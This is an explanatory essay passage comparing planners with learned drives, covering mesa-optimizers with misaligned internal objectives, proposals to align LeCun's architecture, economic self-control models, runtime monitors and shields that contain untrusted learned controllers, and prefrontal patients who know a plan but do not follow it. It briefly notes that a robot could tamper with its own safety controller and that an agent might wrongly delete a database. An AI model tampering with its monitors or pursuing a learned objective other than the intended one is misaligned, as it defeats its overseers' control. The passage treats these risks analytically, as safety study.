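π(a | s) = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strongly the most visited move dominates. Suppose the network gives a move a 20% probability, but the search spends 60 of its 100 visits on it. When τ is 1, the network's new training target for that move is 60%, and later searches of similar positions will favour it from the start. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that this loop improves play only while the value estimates are accurate enough.

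Engineers call this kind of copying distillation, and it can preserve most of a planner's skill. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a network to imitate a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move in the board game Hex. The trained network won 87 of 162 games against that search without looking any moves ahead. When the network guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the search alone. A search with twice as many simulations but no network won only 56%.

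In their method, each move's score in the search includes a bonus of

100 · π̂(a | s) / (n(s, a) + 1),

where π̂ is the network's probability for the move and n counts earlier visits. A move to which the network gives 50% starts with a bonus of 50, and one to which it gives 0.1% starts with 0.1. The policy therefore has a large influence on which moves the search examines first. After 99 visits the first bonus has shrunk to 0.5, so a long search can discover that the policy was wrong, whereas a short one may never get that far.

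In a robot, a copied plan can therefore persist as a learned drive, as in LeCun's Mode 1, and here that drive also influences the planner. A policy that has copied a thousand trips to the plate will steer the search towards the plate even after the written goal changes. Neither AlphaZero nor the Hex program faced this problem, because the aim of the game never changed. Their success shows that a planner and a policy can improve each other under a fixed objective, but a planner that governs learned drives must also be able to redirect them when the goal changes.

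### The worry about learned objectives

If training can produce a planner, it can also produce the objective the planner pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that searches for outputs scoring well on an internal objective. Programmers choose the objective used in training, but not the internal one. Training selects models by their behaviour, so it cannot distinguish between internal objectives that produce the same behaviour in every training situation.

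Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the second objective would navigate competently to a red object instead of a door. If a planner gave this agent the subgoal "door", the agent could still search skilfully for red things.

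Hubinger and colleagues also offer a simple model of when training would favour a policy that searches for itself. Let P be the total optimisation that training can provide, N the number of situations that each need a different solution, x the optimisation that the policy performs while running, and f(x) the training effort needed to create that ability. Training then favours the x that maximises

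(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose each unit of x takes 10 units of training effort. Spread across N situations, an extra unit takes 10/N units of effort per situation and adds a benefit of 1 in each. The benefit exceeds the effort when there are more than 10 situations, so the policy should then do its own searching. The numbers are invented and the model is crude, but it suggests that general-purpose policies are more likely than specialised policies to contain planners.

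In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimizers mainly in future systems. Taufeeque and colleagues now present their Sokoban network as a real mesa-optimizer, but they describe the mismatch between its learned value and its training reward as benign. The case confirms that mesa-optimizers exist but provides no evidence of a harmful objective.

Hubinger and colleagues' analysis also contains an argument for LeCun's side. If engineers build in an explicit search, the policy has less need to develop its own, and they can train the objective directly to predict the intended reward. Byrnes also thinks a hidden planner is unlikely in a system with a separate world model and critic, and he worries more about the built-in planner working exactly as designed. But even a directly trained objective can be wrong in situations unlike those in training, so the problem of scoring remains.

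### Replies

A planner can depend on learned values and still choose correctly. In the stove and plate example, the critic's cost of 5 for the stove may be accurate, perhaps because the ring is still hot and the bowl would melt. Plan B is then the better choice even by the engineers' standard, since the damage would show up later as intrinsic cost. But if the true later cost of the stove plan is only 1, its total should have been 3, and the critic's error has overridden the user's objective. Someone who reads only the written objective cannot tell these cases apart. Control therefore also requires checking the critic, especially where it reverses the written objective's ranking.

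*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes automating a related check by adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. The controller records how much of a plan's score normally comes from social costs and how much from practical ones such as power and resources. Practical costs should dominate when a robot opens a cabinet to look for a knife, but social costs should usually dominate when it plans a whole day among people. If practical costs make up an unusually large share of a plan's score, the controller makes the system plan again at a higher level or adjusts the part that proposes actions.

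By the proposal's own account, the controller could fail unexpectedly or the robot could tamper with it. The proposal also suggests adding critics trained to judge whether a plan's ethics, science and reasoning are sound, but one commenter objected that they had no idea what code to write for this. The controller is easier to imagine as a program, and it could show that practical drawbacks had decided a choice. But its baseline for a normal balance would also come from past data, so it too could go wrong in an unfamiliar situation.

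Byrnes's own plan, which Herd favours, is to set the learned values directly by linking a concept such as human flourishing to the critic. LeCun's modular design would help because developers know where the critic is stored and what it does. With good enough tools for interpreting the critic, they could check what the system values without first writing a perfect cost function. The Sokoban experiments provide some evidence that people can locate and change what steers a network, although a route on a small grid is much easier to identify than human flourishing.

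Byrnes claims only that his proposals make a good outcome seem possible, not that they are safe. The chosen concept might cover cases its developers never considered. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revision of his series, still treats reward function design as an unsolved technical problem.

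## The case for limiting what the drives can do instead of commanding them

LeCun and Byrnes disagree about whether anyone can write the objective a planner needs, but both want the planner's objective to decide what the system does. A less ambitious approach leaves the learned drives as they are and removes the options through which they could do harm. Economists developed this idea to explain how people keep themselves from overspending, and control engineers used it for machines whose best controller they could not verify.

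### The planner and the doers

*An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler, working paper 1977, journal article 1981) divides a person into a planner, who cares about the whole of life, and a series of doers, one for each period, who each care only about their own period. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of Thaler's Nobel-winning work, describes people who fail to carry out their best plans "even if they can compute them".

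If doer t gets utility Zₜ from consuming cₜ, and Y is all the money there is, the planner's problem is to maximise

V(Z₁, …, Z_T) subject to c₁ + … + c_T ≤ Y.

Suppose a person has 300 units to spend over three periods, spending c in a period gives utility √c, and the planner adds up the three utilities. An even split gives a total of 3 × √100 = 30. If the first doer spends everything, the other two get nothing and the total is √300, or about 17.3.

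The planner has two tools. One is to alter the doers' incentives. In the later version of the model that Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, sets out, the planner applies an amount of willpower θ, which bends a doer's utility curve until it peaks at the planned level of spending. The doer then has no wish to spend more, but the willpower itself costs utility. A simple invented form is

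Z = √c − θc,

which peaks at c = 1/(4θ²). With θ at 0.05, a doer stops at 100 units, but the willpower takes away 5 of the 10 units of utility that the spending would have brought. The last doer needs no restraint, since it can only spend what is left. An even split therefore yields 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. The planner does slightly better by holding the first two doers to 50 each and leaving 200 for the last.

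The other tool is a rule, such as a cap of 100 units per period. Each doer spends up to the cap, and the planner needs no willpower.

| Arrangement | Spending in each period | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| First doer spends everything | 300, 0, 0 | 17.3 |
| Willpower, even split | 100, 100, 100 | 20 |
| Willpower, best split | 50, 50, 200 | 21.2 |
| Spending rule | 100, 100, 100 | 30 |

The rule works only if something enforces it. Some limits are external, as when a lender refuses further credit. Others are internal, such as "don't dip into capital", and in Shefrin's account habit enforces these, though some of these habits fail. An internal rule therefore relies on one learned drive to restrain another. Shefrin also gives protected savings an "entry fee", a fixed psychological penalty for touching them, which he compares to a guardrail that may inhibit a person without stopping them.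 Because the fee is the same whatever the size of the withdrawal, a person who does withdraw money will take a substantial amount.

External limits are more dependable than commands. Economists call setting them up in advance precommitment. In 1956, Robert Strotz opened the founding paper on the subject with Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He gives the order before the temptation begins, and other people enforce it. Strotz's everyday examples include Christmas clubs, which are savings schemes that people join despite the poor interest. Shefrin gives the example of a person who cuts up a credit card.

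### What self-control costs and what a limit saves

Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, put a price on restraint. Their model has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. All of them value the outcome of the present period in the same way, and they differ only in how much they care about the future. The long-run self can change what the short-run self prefers, at a cost proportional to the temptation it has to overcome:

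C = γ · [u(best available option) − u(chosen option)].

With logarithmic utility and a discount factor δ, a person who has access to all of their wealth saves the fraction

a = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

in every period. If δ is 0.9 and self-control is free, the person saves 90%. When γ is 1, the share falls to about 82%, and when γ is 5, it falls to 60%. The long-run self could still force saving up to 90%, but it gives way because doing so costs too much.

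A limit removes this cost. In an extension of the model, the person visits a bank, where there is nothing to buy, and later spends money at a nightclub. At the bank, the long-run self withdraws exactly the 10% it wants spent. The short-run self then spends all the cash at the nightclub, and the person saves 90% again, however large γ is.

Rationing cash works less well against spending opportunities that the planner did not foresee or cannot close off. If the person unexpectedly receives money in the nightclub, they spend all of any sum up to γ times their pocket cash. With $300 in pocket, they spend any windfall up to $15 if γ is 0.05, and up to $105 if γ is 0.35. Someone who knows that a cash machine in the nightclub will pay out $300 can bring $300 less, but if they meant to spend less than $300 in total, they will need self-control even if they bring no cash.

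In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) identified a technical weakness in their own model. When the short-run self cares only about the current period, adding periods in which nobody makes a decision changes the predictions too much. They corrected this by making the short-run self slightly less short-sighted, and they added a mental resource that self-control uses up. Researchers dispute whether people have such a resource, but the case for the bank does not depend on it, since a person carrying only the planned cash does not need self-control to avoid spending more.

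### A switch and a verified fallback

Engineers who put a neural network in charge of a machine also have a capable component they cannot fully trust. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that good design, testing and formal verification all provide evidence about such a network, but that none alone can guarantee the network will face only situations its developers anticipated. The paper therefore adds a layer of protection that operates while the machine runs.

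That layer is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers have since used it in flight control and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. An untrusted high-performance controller normally runs the machine. A simple safe controller can take over, often just to stop the machine. A monitor decides which of the two is in charge.

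The monitor does not wait for danger. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, state the rule: the untrusted controller may stay in charge as long as the safe one is certain to be able to recover the machine. If x is the present state, Δ the time until the next check and R the set of recoverable states, the condition is

Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R,

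which means that every state the machine could reach before the next check must still be recoverable. A car speeding towards a cliff leaves R long before it leaves the road.

The monitor switches too late if engineers overestimate R, and too early if they underestimate it, which wastes the learned controller's abilities. Jäger and colleagues certified many regions in advance for different ranges of conditions, and had the monitor assemble the applicable one as the robot drove. They tested the method on a wheeled robot whose learned controller copied demonstrations, and the robot stayed safe even when they deliberately introduced faults. The monitor's decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the time between two control commands.

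Nesti and colleagues ran the monitor and the safe controller in a separate virtual machine, so that a fault or an attack on the neural network could not reach them. Like Ulysses tied up by his crew, the network cannot loosen its own restraints. The fallback should also work differently from the network it backs up. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), running several copies of a component gives little protection against a design fault they all share.

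Simplex does not require the learned policy to behave in any particular way. Its monitor checks only where the machine could end up, so it responds the same way to a drive towards the plate, a misread command or a random error. Safety therefore depends much less on whether the plan caused the action than on whether the monitor steps in on time.

### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield intervenes in individual actions, where Simplex hands over the whole machine. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, gave learned policies their first well-known shields of this kind. They compute the shield by solving a game between the system, which picks actions, and its environment, which picks whatever happens next. The winning region W contains every state from which the system can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does. If g is the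 present state of the game, l the latest observation and δ the function that gives the next state, the shield permits an action a only when

δ(g, l, a) ∈ W.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank that holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear on the valve, each setting has to last at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres, before any overflow begins. When the water gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Between these limits the policy can choose either setting, for instance to save energy, as long as it keeps each one for three seconds. They prove that their shield forbids an action only when the action could lead to a violation.

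The shield can sit in front of the policy and give it a list of safe actions, or sit behind it and replace unsafe choices. In the second position, it may leave a bad drive unchanged or even strengthen it. If training credits the policy's unsafe choice with the reward earned by the shield's replacement, choosing the unsafe action can become part of the best policy. Penalising the unsafe choice doesn't guarantee that the policy will stop making it, so the shield has to stay on after training either way.

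In LeCun's design, a large enough saving of effort can outweigh the guardrails, and the guardrails do not directly control Mode 1, which acts without planning. A shield applies to every action, whether it comes from a planner or a reflex, and blocks unsafe ones no matter how much they would help with the task.

Robot arms move continuously, and for them engineers often use control barrier functions. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to an obstacle. The filter then requires

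dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

so the arm may approach the obstacle only at a speed that shrinks as the gap does. With α(h) = 10h, an arm 10 centimetres away may close in at up to 1 metre per second, and an arm 1 centimetre away at up to 0.1. When the policy asks for more, the filter finds the permitted movement closest to the one requested.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, put such a filter, called AEGIS, on π0.5 and tested it in simulated table-top scenes with added obstacles. The share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because an unfiltered arm knocks over objects that then block its way. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies the barrier condition while the policy is still generating its movement, and reports 82.81% of runs without a collision and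 81.62% task success on the same benchmark.

These are large gains, but the arm still hit something in almost a third of runs, even though the filter has a mathematical proof behind it. The proof assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and drawn a shape that fully encloses it. Hu and colleagues trace most of the remaining collisions to failures of perception, and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not cover. The perception failures are like the kitchen robot's missed hand, where the system enforces the limit correctly but is wrong about what is on the table.

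The filter also created a distribution shift. It sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the policy's training, where the policy behaved erratically and failed to return to its task. On the longest tasks, the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Limiting a policy's actions can therefore make the policy less reliable, even while preventing accidents.

The dependence on perception is clearer when obstacles move. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested π0.5 with and without a filter. Averaged over four sets of tasks, the arm hit a moving obstacle in 76% of runs without a filter, 71% with a filter that located the obstacle once at the start, and 27% with one that updated every position at each step. On one set, the filter that looked only once did not help, with collisions in 90.5% of runs against 90.0% without it.

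The better filter identifies the object the arm is supposed to touch by checking which object one part of the policy's network attends to most. This is fast, but it makes the filter less independent of the policy. If a learned drive pulls the arm towards the plate, the filter will probably treat the plate as the target and allow the movement.

### A shield with the wrong braking distance

A small calculation shows what a shield needs from its model of the world. A robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, and 0.1 seconds pass before the brakes act. Its stopping distance is

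d = vt + v²/(2b) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 1) = 2.2 metres,

where v is the speed, t the delay and b the braking. An engineer can build the shield around this figure. As long as the nearest obstacle is more than 2.2 metres away, the policy may drive as it likes, and at 2.2 metres the shield brakes. On the floor for which the engineer measured the braking, this works with any policy, including one whose drives would send it straight at the wall.

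Now the robot rolls onto a polished floor that halves its braking. The stopping distance becomes 0.2 + 4/(2 × 0.5) = 4.2 metres. The shield still triggers braking only at 2.2 metres, so the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second. The policy hasn't changed and the shield has followed its rule exactly, but between 4.2 and 2.2 metres from the obstacle, the robot could no longer stop in time, although the shield still classified those states as recoverable.

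A shield moves the problem of distribution shift from the policy to the model of the environment. This is often an improvement, because an engineer can measure a braking figure but can't measure a policy's response to every new scene. However, the guarantee holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use to define the shield, the game counts as won if the environment does something the model excludes, and nothing is guaranteed after that.

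The engineer can assume the worst floor from the start. The robot then has to keep 4.2 metres clear at full speed, or slow to about 1.4 metres per second wherever something might be 2.2 metres away. These restrictions also apply on dry floors, where they aren't needed, and they still don't protect the robot on ice. Alternatively, the robot can adapt the limit as it drives, as Jäger and colleagues do with their prepared regions. It might test its brakes gently now and then and look up the matching distance. This recovers the lost speed, provided the robot recognises the slippery floor at least 4.2 metres before it needs to stop.

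### Tasks without a physical boundary

Safe states are easy to specify when they can be measured in metres or litres, but much of what language-model agents do has no such measure. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) considers agents that propose changes to a company's cloud computing systems. Such a change can satisfy every formal rule and still be a mistake, for instance if the agent deletes a database that it wrongly takes for an unused copy. The paper proposes a gate that every change must pass. Software can strictly enforce the gate's procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

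A defender of limits can answer that the bank in Fudenberg and Levine's model works by limiting the amount spent, without having to identify foolish purchases. Similarly, a company can cap what an agent spends, give it read-only access to most files or enforce the steps of a plan it has approved, without defining good work. The Simplex condition also partly applies. If the database has a backup, the company can let the agent delete it and restore it later if the deletion was a mistake. The company cannot undo leaking a password or sending an email that a customer has read, so those actions need a stricter rule.

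Limiting what the drives can do works in many cases, but such limits are blunt. An agent that needs the power to delete files for legitimate work can misuse it, and a cap on spending still allows many small bad purchases. There may also be no verified fallback. GURU's rules engine can switch to one because its learned agents work on engineering problems for which validated solvers and collision-avoidance programs already exist. Nobody has a validated program for answering a difficult letter, so the fallback there is to stop and ask a person.

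### A veto and an aim

The other objection is that a limit can only rule actions out, not make the robot do what the user asked. π0.5 failed all 80 times it was told to put the bowl on the stove. A collision filter would not have stopped it from moving the bowl smoothly to the plate instead, since that endangers nobody, so the robot would have been safe but still failed every time.

A limit is enough to produce the best outcome in the economic models, but only under an assumption that may not hold for robots. The short-run self in the dual-self model wants the right thing for the present period and merely neglects the future, so once it has the right amount of cash, it can choose how to spend it. A robot's drive towards the plate doesn't aim at the right thing even in the present, and a budget won't make it aim to serve the user.

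A more practical reply is that the planner can tighten the limits for each subgoal. While the goal is the stove, the planner could rule out the plate. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a shield that works well for this. The policy ranks its preferred actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one it permits. If the policy's only options are the plate and the stove, the shield will take the stove.

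With more options, blocking the drive's first choice can still send the robot to the wrong place. Suppose that, based on the scene alone, the policy gives the plate a 99% chance, the drawer 0.6% and the stove 0.4%. If the planner rules out the plate, the drawer becomes the most likely choice, at 60%. To get the bowl to the stove, the planner would have to rule out the drawer and everything else too, which amounts to commanding the policy to use the stove. The policy would still need the skill to do that, and without it the robot will stand still, holding the bowl.

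## What prefrontal damage shows about knowing a plan and following it

A planner's command is useful only if something acts on it. People can describe a correct plan aloud and still do something else. This is clearest after damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, which neuroscientists commonly link to planning and self-control.

The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria asked patients with prefrontal damage to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, a patient might say "I must raise my hand!" and make no attempt to raise it. Duncan and Baddeley retell this case in *The central executive component of working memory*, along with one of Baddeley's own, in which a patient received scissors and string and was told not to cut the string yet. The patient began cutting at once, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he carried on while saying he knew he was not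 to cut it.

These cases contradict the premise that a sound plan produces the planned action, but they are anecdotes. Duncan and Baddeley note that earlier researchers had reported such behaviour only as occasional and unpredictable. More systematic studies show less dramatic effects.

### EVR and the errands

The best-known patient is EVR, an accountant whom Eslinger and Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a large tumour, leaving damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. Before the operation, he was happily married, had two children and was a leader in his community, according to *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* reports that afterwards he divorced twice in two years, drifted through several jobs and went bankrupt in a risky business venture. Choosing a restaurant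 could take him two hours or more. Yet Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, put his IQ above 130 and report high scores on tests of executive function, the group of skills that includes planning and holding back a response. Because he tested so well, people thought he was faking his difficulties.

It is not clear that EVR had sound plans and failed to follow them. During the two hours he needed to pick a restaurant, he had not yet settled on a plan, and his business venture was a bad plan that he did carry out. *Changes in Cognition and Decision Making Capacity Following Brain Tumour Resection* describes a patient with damage in the same region who could consider the consequences of a decision and predict its likely outcome, but had difficulty choosing an option or carrying it out. The difficulty with choosing fits Hume's point that predictions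 alone give no reason to prefer one plan to another.

Shallice and Burgess came closer to testing the premise. Their *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991) reports on three patients with head injuries that involved the prefrontal cortex. In one test, the patients had to run errands on a London street, including buying a brown loaf and collecting the information they needed to send a postcard, while spending as little money as possible. In the other, they had to organise six tasks for themselves. All three had severe difficulties, typically because they spent too long on one task.

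The same patients scored well on perception, language and intelligence, and two of them did well on other tests of frontal lobe function. Shallice and Burgess also ruled out memory and motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients had formed the right intentions but could not reactivate them after a delay when nothing in front of them reminded them. A kitchen robot would have the same problem if its planner scheduled turning off the stove in ten minutes, but the robot did so only if it happened to be looking at the stove.

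An abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* separates planning from following a plan more directly. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did badly on an adapted version of the six-task test. They were more likely to break its rules, but the strategy they had planned did not cause their poor performance.

### Old rules and nearby objects

In the Wisconsin card sorting test, people sort cards by the colour, shape or number of the symbols on them, and the correct rule changes from time to time. *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function* (Miller and Cohen, 2001) reports that people with prefrontal damage learn the initial rule without much difficulty but cannot adapt when it changes. Many keep using the old rule, and Stokes (2017) locates the problem at the point where negative feedback should make them switch.

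The card test does not establish that the patient had a new plan, even though the errors look like a learned drive overriding one. The patient has to infer the new rule from being told that a choice was wrong, and may have failed to do so. Card sorting also depends on fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in schizophrenia* summarises studies of patients with frontal lesions, Parkinson's disease or frontotemporal dementia. Their lower fluid intelligence entirely explained their poor card sorting, but not their poor performance on multitasking tests. The errands are therefore better evidence than the cards that a patient can know a plan and still fail to follow it.

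In 1983, Lhermitte described patients who grasped and used objects he presented to them, although nobody had asked them to. He named this utilisation behaviour. In a later study, he and his colleagues found it, or a related tendency to imitate, in 96% of 29 patients with damage limited to the frontal lobes. They suggested that the parietal lobes prompt such actions and that healthy frontal lobes inhibit them.

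*The origins of utilization behaviour* describes a patient who picked up irrelevant objects even when he was supposed to be doing something else and nobody had drawn his attention to them. This answers the objection that a patient might reasonably take an object placed in front of him as an invitation to use it. The patient picked up objects most often in the brief intervals between tasks, and more often during tasks that involved listening and speaking than during tasks that involved looking and moving. The drive to use objects seems to have influenced him most when the current task left his hands free.

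Utilisation behaviour is not a dependable sign of frontal damage, however. *“Frontal lobe” utilization behavior associated with paramedian thalamic infarction* (1991) describes a case after a stroke in the thalamus, deep in the brain. At least one comparison found no difference in utilisation behaviour between patients with frontal damage, patients with temporal lobe damage and healthy people.

### Goal neglect in healthy people

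Duncan and Baddeley looked for a task in which people would know what to do but not do it, often enough to measure. In their task, pairs of letters or numbers appear side by side on a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds. At the start, the person is told which side to watch, and has to repeat the letters on that side aloud and ignore the numbers. After the tenth of thirteen pairs, a plus or minus sign appears. A plus means the person should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left.

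All 90 healthy adults, aged 29 to 47, could state the rule correctly before and after the first 12 trials. As a reminder, a piece of paper marked PLUS lay to their right and one marked MINUS to their left. Even so, 15 of them ignored the sign throughout those trials, and 14 of these stayed on the side where they had started. Five of seven patients with mainly frontal damage failed.

The healthy people who failed were capable of doing the task. After the experimenters drew more attention to the sign, 7 of the 15 began to respond to it and did the rest of the task correctly. In a group of 41 people aged 60 to 70, the experimenters eventually pointed out every error, and everyone succeeded by the end. Once people had responded correctly, they rarely went back to ignoring the sign.

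The order of the instructions could matter too. In another experiment, 38 people also had to press a key when a dot appeared. Those who heard about the dots before the letters missed an average of 3.17 dots in the first block, compared with 6.61 for those who heard about the dots last. The groups were small, and Duncan and Baddeley wanted to see the result repeated.

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, gave the name goal neglect to cases where a person disregards a requirement despite having understood and remembered it. It tends to occur when a task is new, errors bring little feedback and several requirements apply at once. Under these conditions it is closely linked to general intelligence. One explanation, summarised in *The effect of high-frequency rTMS over left DLPFC and fluid abilities*, is that people turn instructions into a limited-capacity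 mental model of the task. As the instructions become more complex, parts drop out of the model or receive too little weight.

The patient figures are rough. If five of seven patients fail, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Duncan and Baddeley found that an ordinary IQ score does not always reflect what frontal patients have lost. Three patients with IQs of 126 to 130 on a standard test scored an average of 30 points lower on a test of unfamiliar problems. A high IQ like EVR's is therefore weak evidence that a patient can still select goals normally.

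### Goals as a bias in a competition

Miller and Cohen's theory explains how a correct goal can fail to determine an action. In their account, many pathways in the brain compete to produce a response, and the one with the most support wins. The prefrontal cortex maintains a pattern of activity that represents the goal and supports the pathways that suit it. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who sets the route but does not move the train.

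Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word printed in another colour, such as GREEN in red ink, and have to name the ink colour. People are more practised at reading words than at naming colours, so the word interferes. People with frontal damage find the task hard, especially when the instructions change frequently.

Suppose the reading pathway has a strength of 5 and the colour-naming pathway a strength of 2. The goal "name the colour" adds an amount g to the colour pathway, so colour naming gets the upper hand only if

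2 + g > 5,

which means that g must exceed 3. Responses also vary by chance. A standard way to turn the difference in strength into a probability is

P(colour) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2 + g − 5)).

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the strength of the goal matters.

| Goal signal g | Colour pathway | Reading pathway | Chance of naming the colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 27% |
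| 4 | 6 | 5 | 73% |
| 6 | 8 | 5 | 95% |
| 9.9 | 11.9 | 5 | 99.9% |

In every row after the first, the person has the right goal. At a strength of 2, they could explain the task perfectly but would still usually read the word. Long tasks can require 99.9% accuracy per step, which takes a goal signal more than three times as strong as the one that produces a tie.

Taking the logarithm of Fang and colleagues' formula for robot policies gives the same kind of sum. The scene's pull towards the plate corresponds to the reading habit, and the instruction corresponds to the goal signal.

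Miller and Cohen's example is a neural network from 1990 that learned both to read words and to name colours. It practised reading words ten times as often as naming colours, so its reading pathway became stronger. The unit for the goal "name the colour" makes the whole colour pathway more responsive, but it contains no information about which colour is on the screen. This separation of goal from colour information may explain why frontal patients can often perform the parts of a skill but not coordinate them. One patient, for example, stirred the coffee before adding the cream.

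The goal also has to stay active. A visitor to England who usually looks left before crossing the road will look right as long as they keep in mind where they are. If that thought fades, they are likely to look left again. After enough crossings, the pathway for looking right becomes strong enough to work without prefrontal support, much as LeCun's Mode 1 takes over actions that the agent first had to plan.

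Arnsten's work suggests that stress can weaken a goal's influence on behaviour even in an undamaged brain. Stress impairs prefrontal function and lets faster responses take over. If stress reduced the goal signal in the Stroop example from 4 to 2, the chance of naming the colour would fall from 73% to 27%, even though the goal and the two pathways were unchanged. A planner that performs well in calm conditions could therefore lose control in an emergency.

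Goals also have to change, so a stronger goal signal would not solve everything. Miller and Cohen describe two typical results of prefrontal damage. Some patients stick to an outdated goal, and others drop the current one in response to irrelevant events. In their theory, the brain learns from reward which goals to represent and when to update them. The theory therefore doesn't have to assume a little person inside the head making the decisions, but it means that the brain's planner is itself a product of training.

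### Recent models of prefrontal planning

Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL*, damaged an artificial planner to see whether it would fail as patients do. They used MuZero, a program that searches ahead like AlphaZero but learns its own world model. It solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs, the shortest full solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

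After experimenters reset MuZero's learned value, its estimate of long-term reward, to random weights, the program did about as well as before on easy and moderate problems but made roughly ten times as many errors on the hardest. Patients with prefrontal damage also complete fewer of the complex problems. Hard problems often require a move that seems to lead away from the goal, and without the value estimate the program has little basis for choosing it. Resetting the policy instead made MuZero over ten times worse on all problems until it had much more time to search. Andrews and colleagues compare this to damage to the cerebellum. The results are preliminary and come from one puzzle.

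Jensen and colleagues propose a circuit that could produce plans in the prefrontal cortex. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *A new theory of planning* (2025) explains that their theory treats planning as filling in missing information, much as the visual system fills in a partly hidden object. Different groups of neurons represent different steps of the future. Neurons excite each other if their steps can belong to the same route, and inhibit each other if they cannot. When the circuit is given a starting point and a goal, its activity settles into a complete route.

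The team also trained artificial networks on planning problems. Networks trained on problems with rapidly changing rewards developed the same kind of circuit, while networks trained on simpler problems did not reliably do so. The team has not yet tested the theory's main predictions in a real brain.

Neither model can reproduce the behavior of Luria's patients, who knew a plan but did not follow it. MuZero always makes the move its search visited most, and Jensen's circuit takes the next action directly from the route. Damage can make their plans worse, but neither model has a competing pathway that could carry out a different action while the plan remains correct.

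Koechlin (2014), in *An evolutionary computational theory of prefrontal executive function in decision-making*, proposes that the prefrontal cortex arbitrates between keeping a learned strategy and creating a new one. It estimates the probability λ that the strategy controlling behaviour still suits the situation. If λ falls below one half, the brain builds a new strategy from a mixture of stored ones.

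Suppose a card sorter is 90% sure of the current rule and expects it to be right nine times out of ten. If the rule no longer applies, right and wrong are equally likely. After one "wrong", the sorter's confidence drops to

λ = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.64.

After another failure, λ is about 0.26, and the sorter switches strategies. If damage kept λ from falling, the old strategy would stay in control however often it failed. Koechlin's planner also depends on past learning, since it builds new strategies from old ones.

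### A small and uneven body of evidence

Case studies provide weaker evidence for the gap between knowing and doing than its fame suggests. Newstead and colleagues screened 20,537 search results and found only 28 relevant documents. Seven were case studies, six of them from before 2000. Nearly half of the academic texts published since then were position articles that cited the same few old cases, and some cited one another.

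Lesions confined to one brain area are also rare. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex* compares 16 patients with damage on one side of the brain to a single patient with damage on both, and describes him as an extremely rare case. Injuries and tumours cross the boundaries between brain areas, so researchers can seldom tell which part of the damage caused which problem.

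Severe damage does not always have these effects either. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* follows a man with a penetrating injury to one frontal lobe, similar to Gage's in 1848. Over eight years of testing, his intellect and social behaviour remained largely intact. Only multitasking tests and brain stimulation showed that his brain was compensating for the damage.

Goal neglect is firmer evidence than the scissors case because it also appears in healthy people, whom researchers can test in larger numbers. But it supports a narrower conclusion, since most people respond to the sign without help and the rest respond once someone corrects them.

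### From patients to machines

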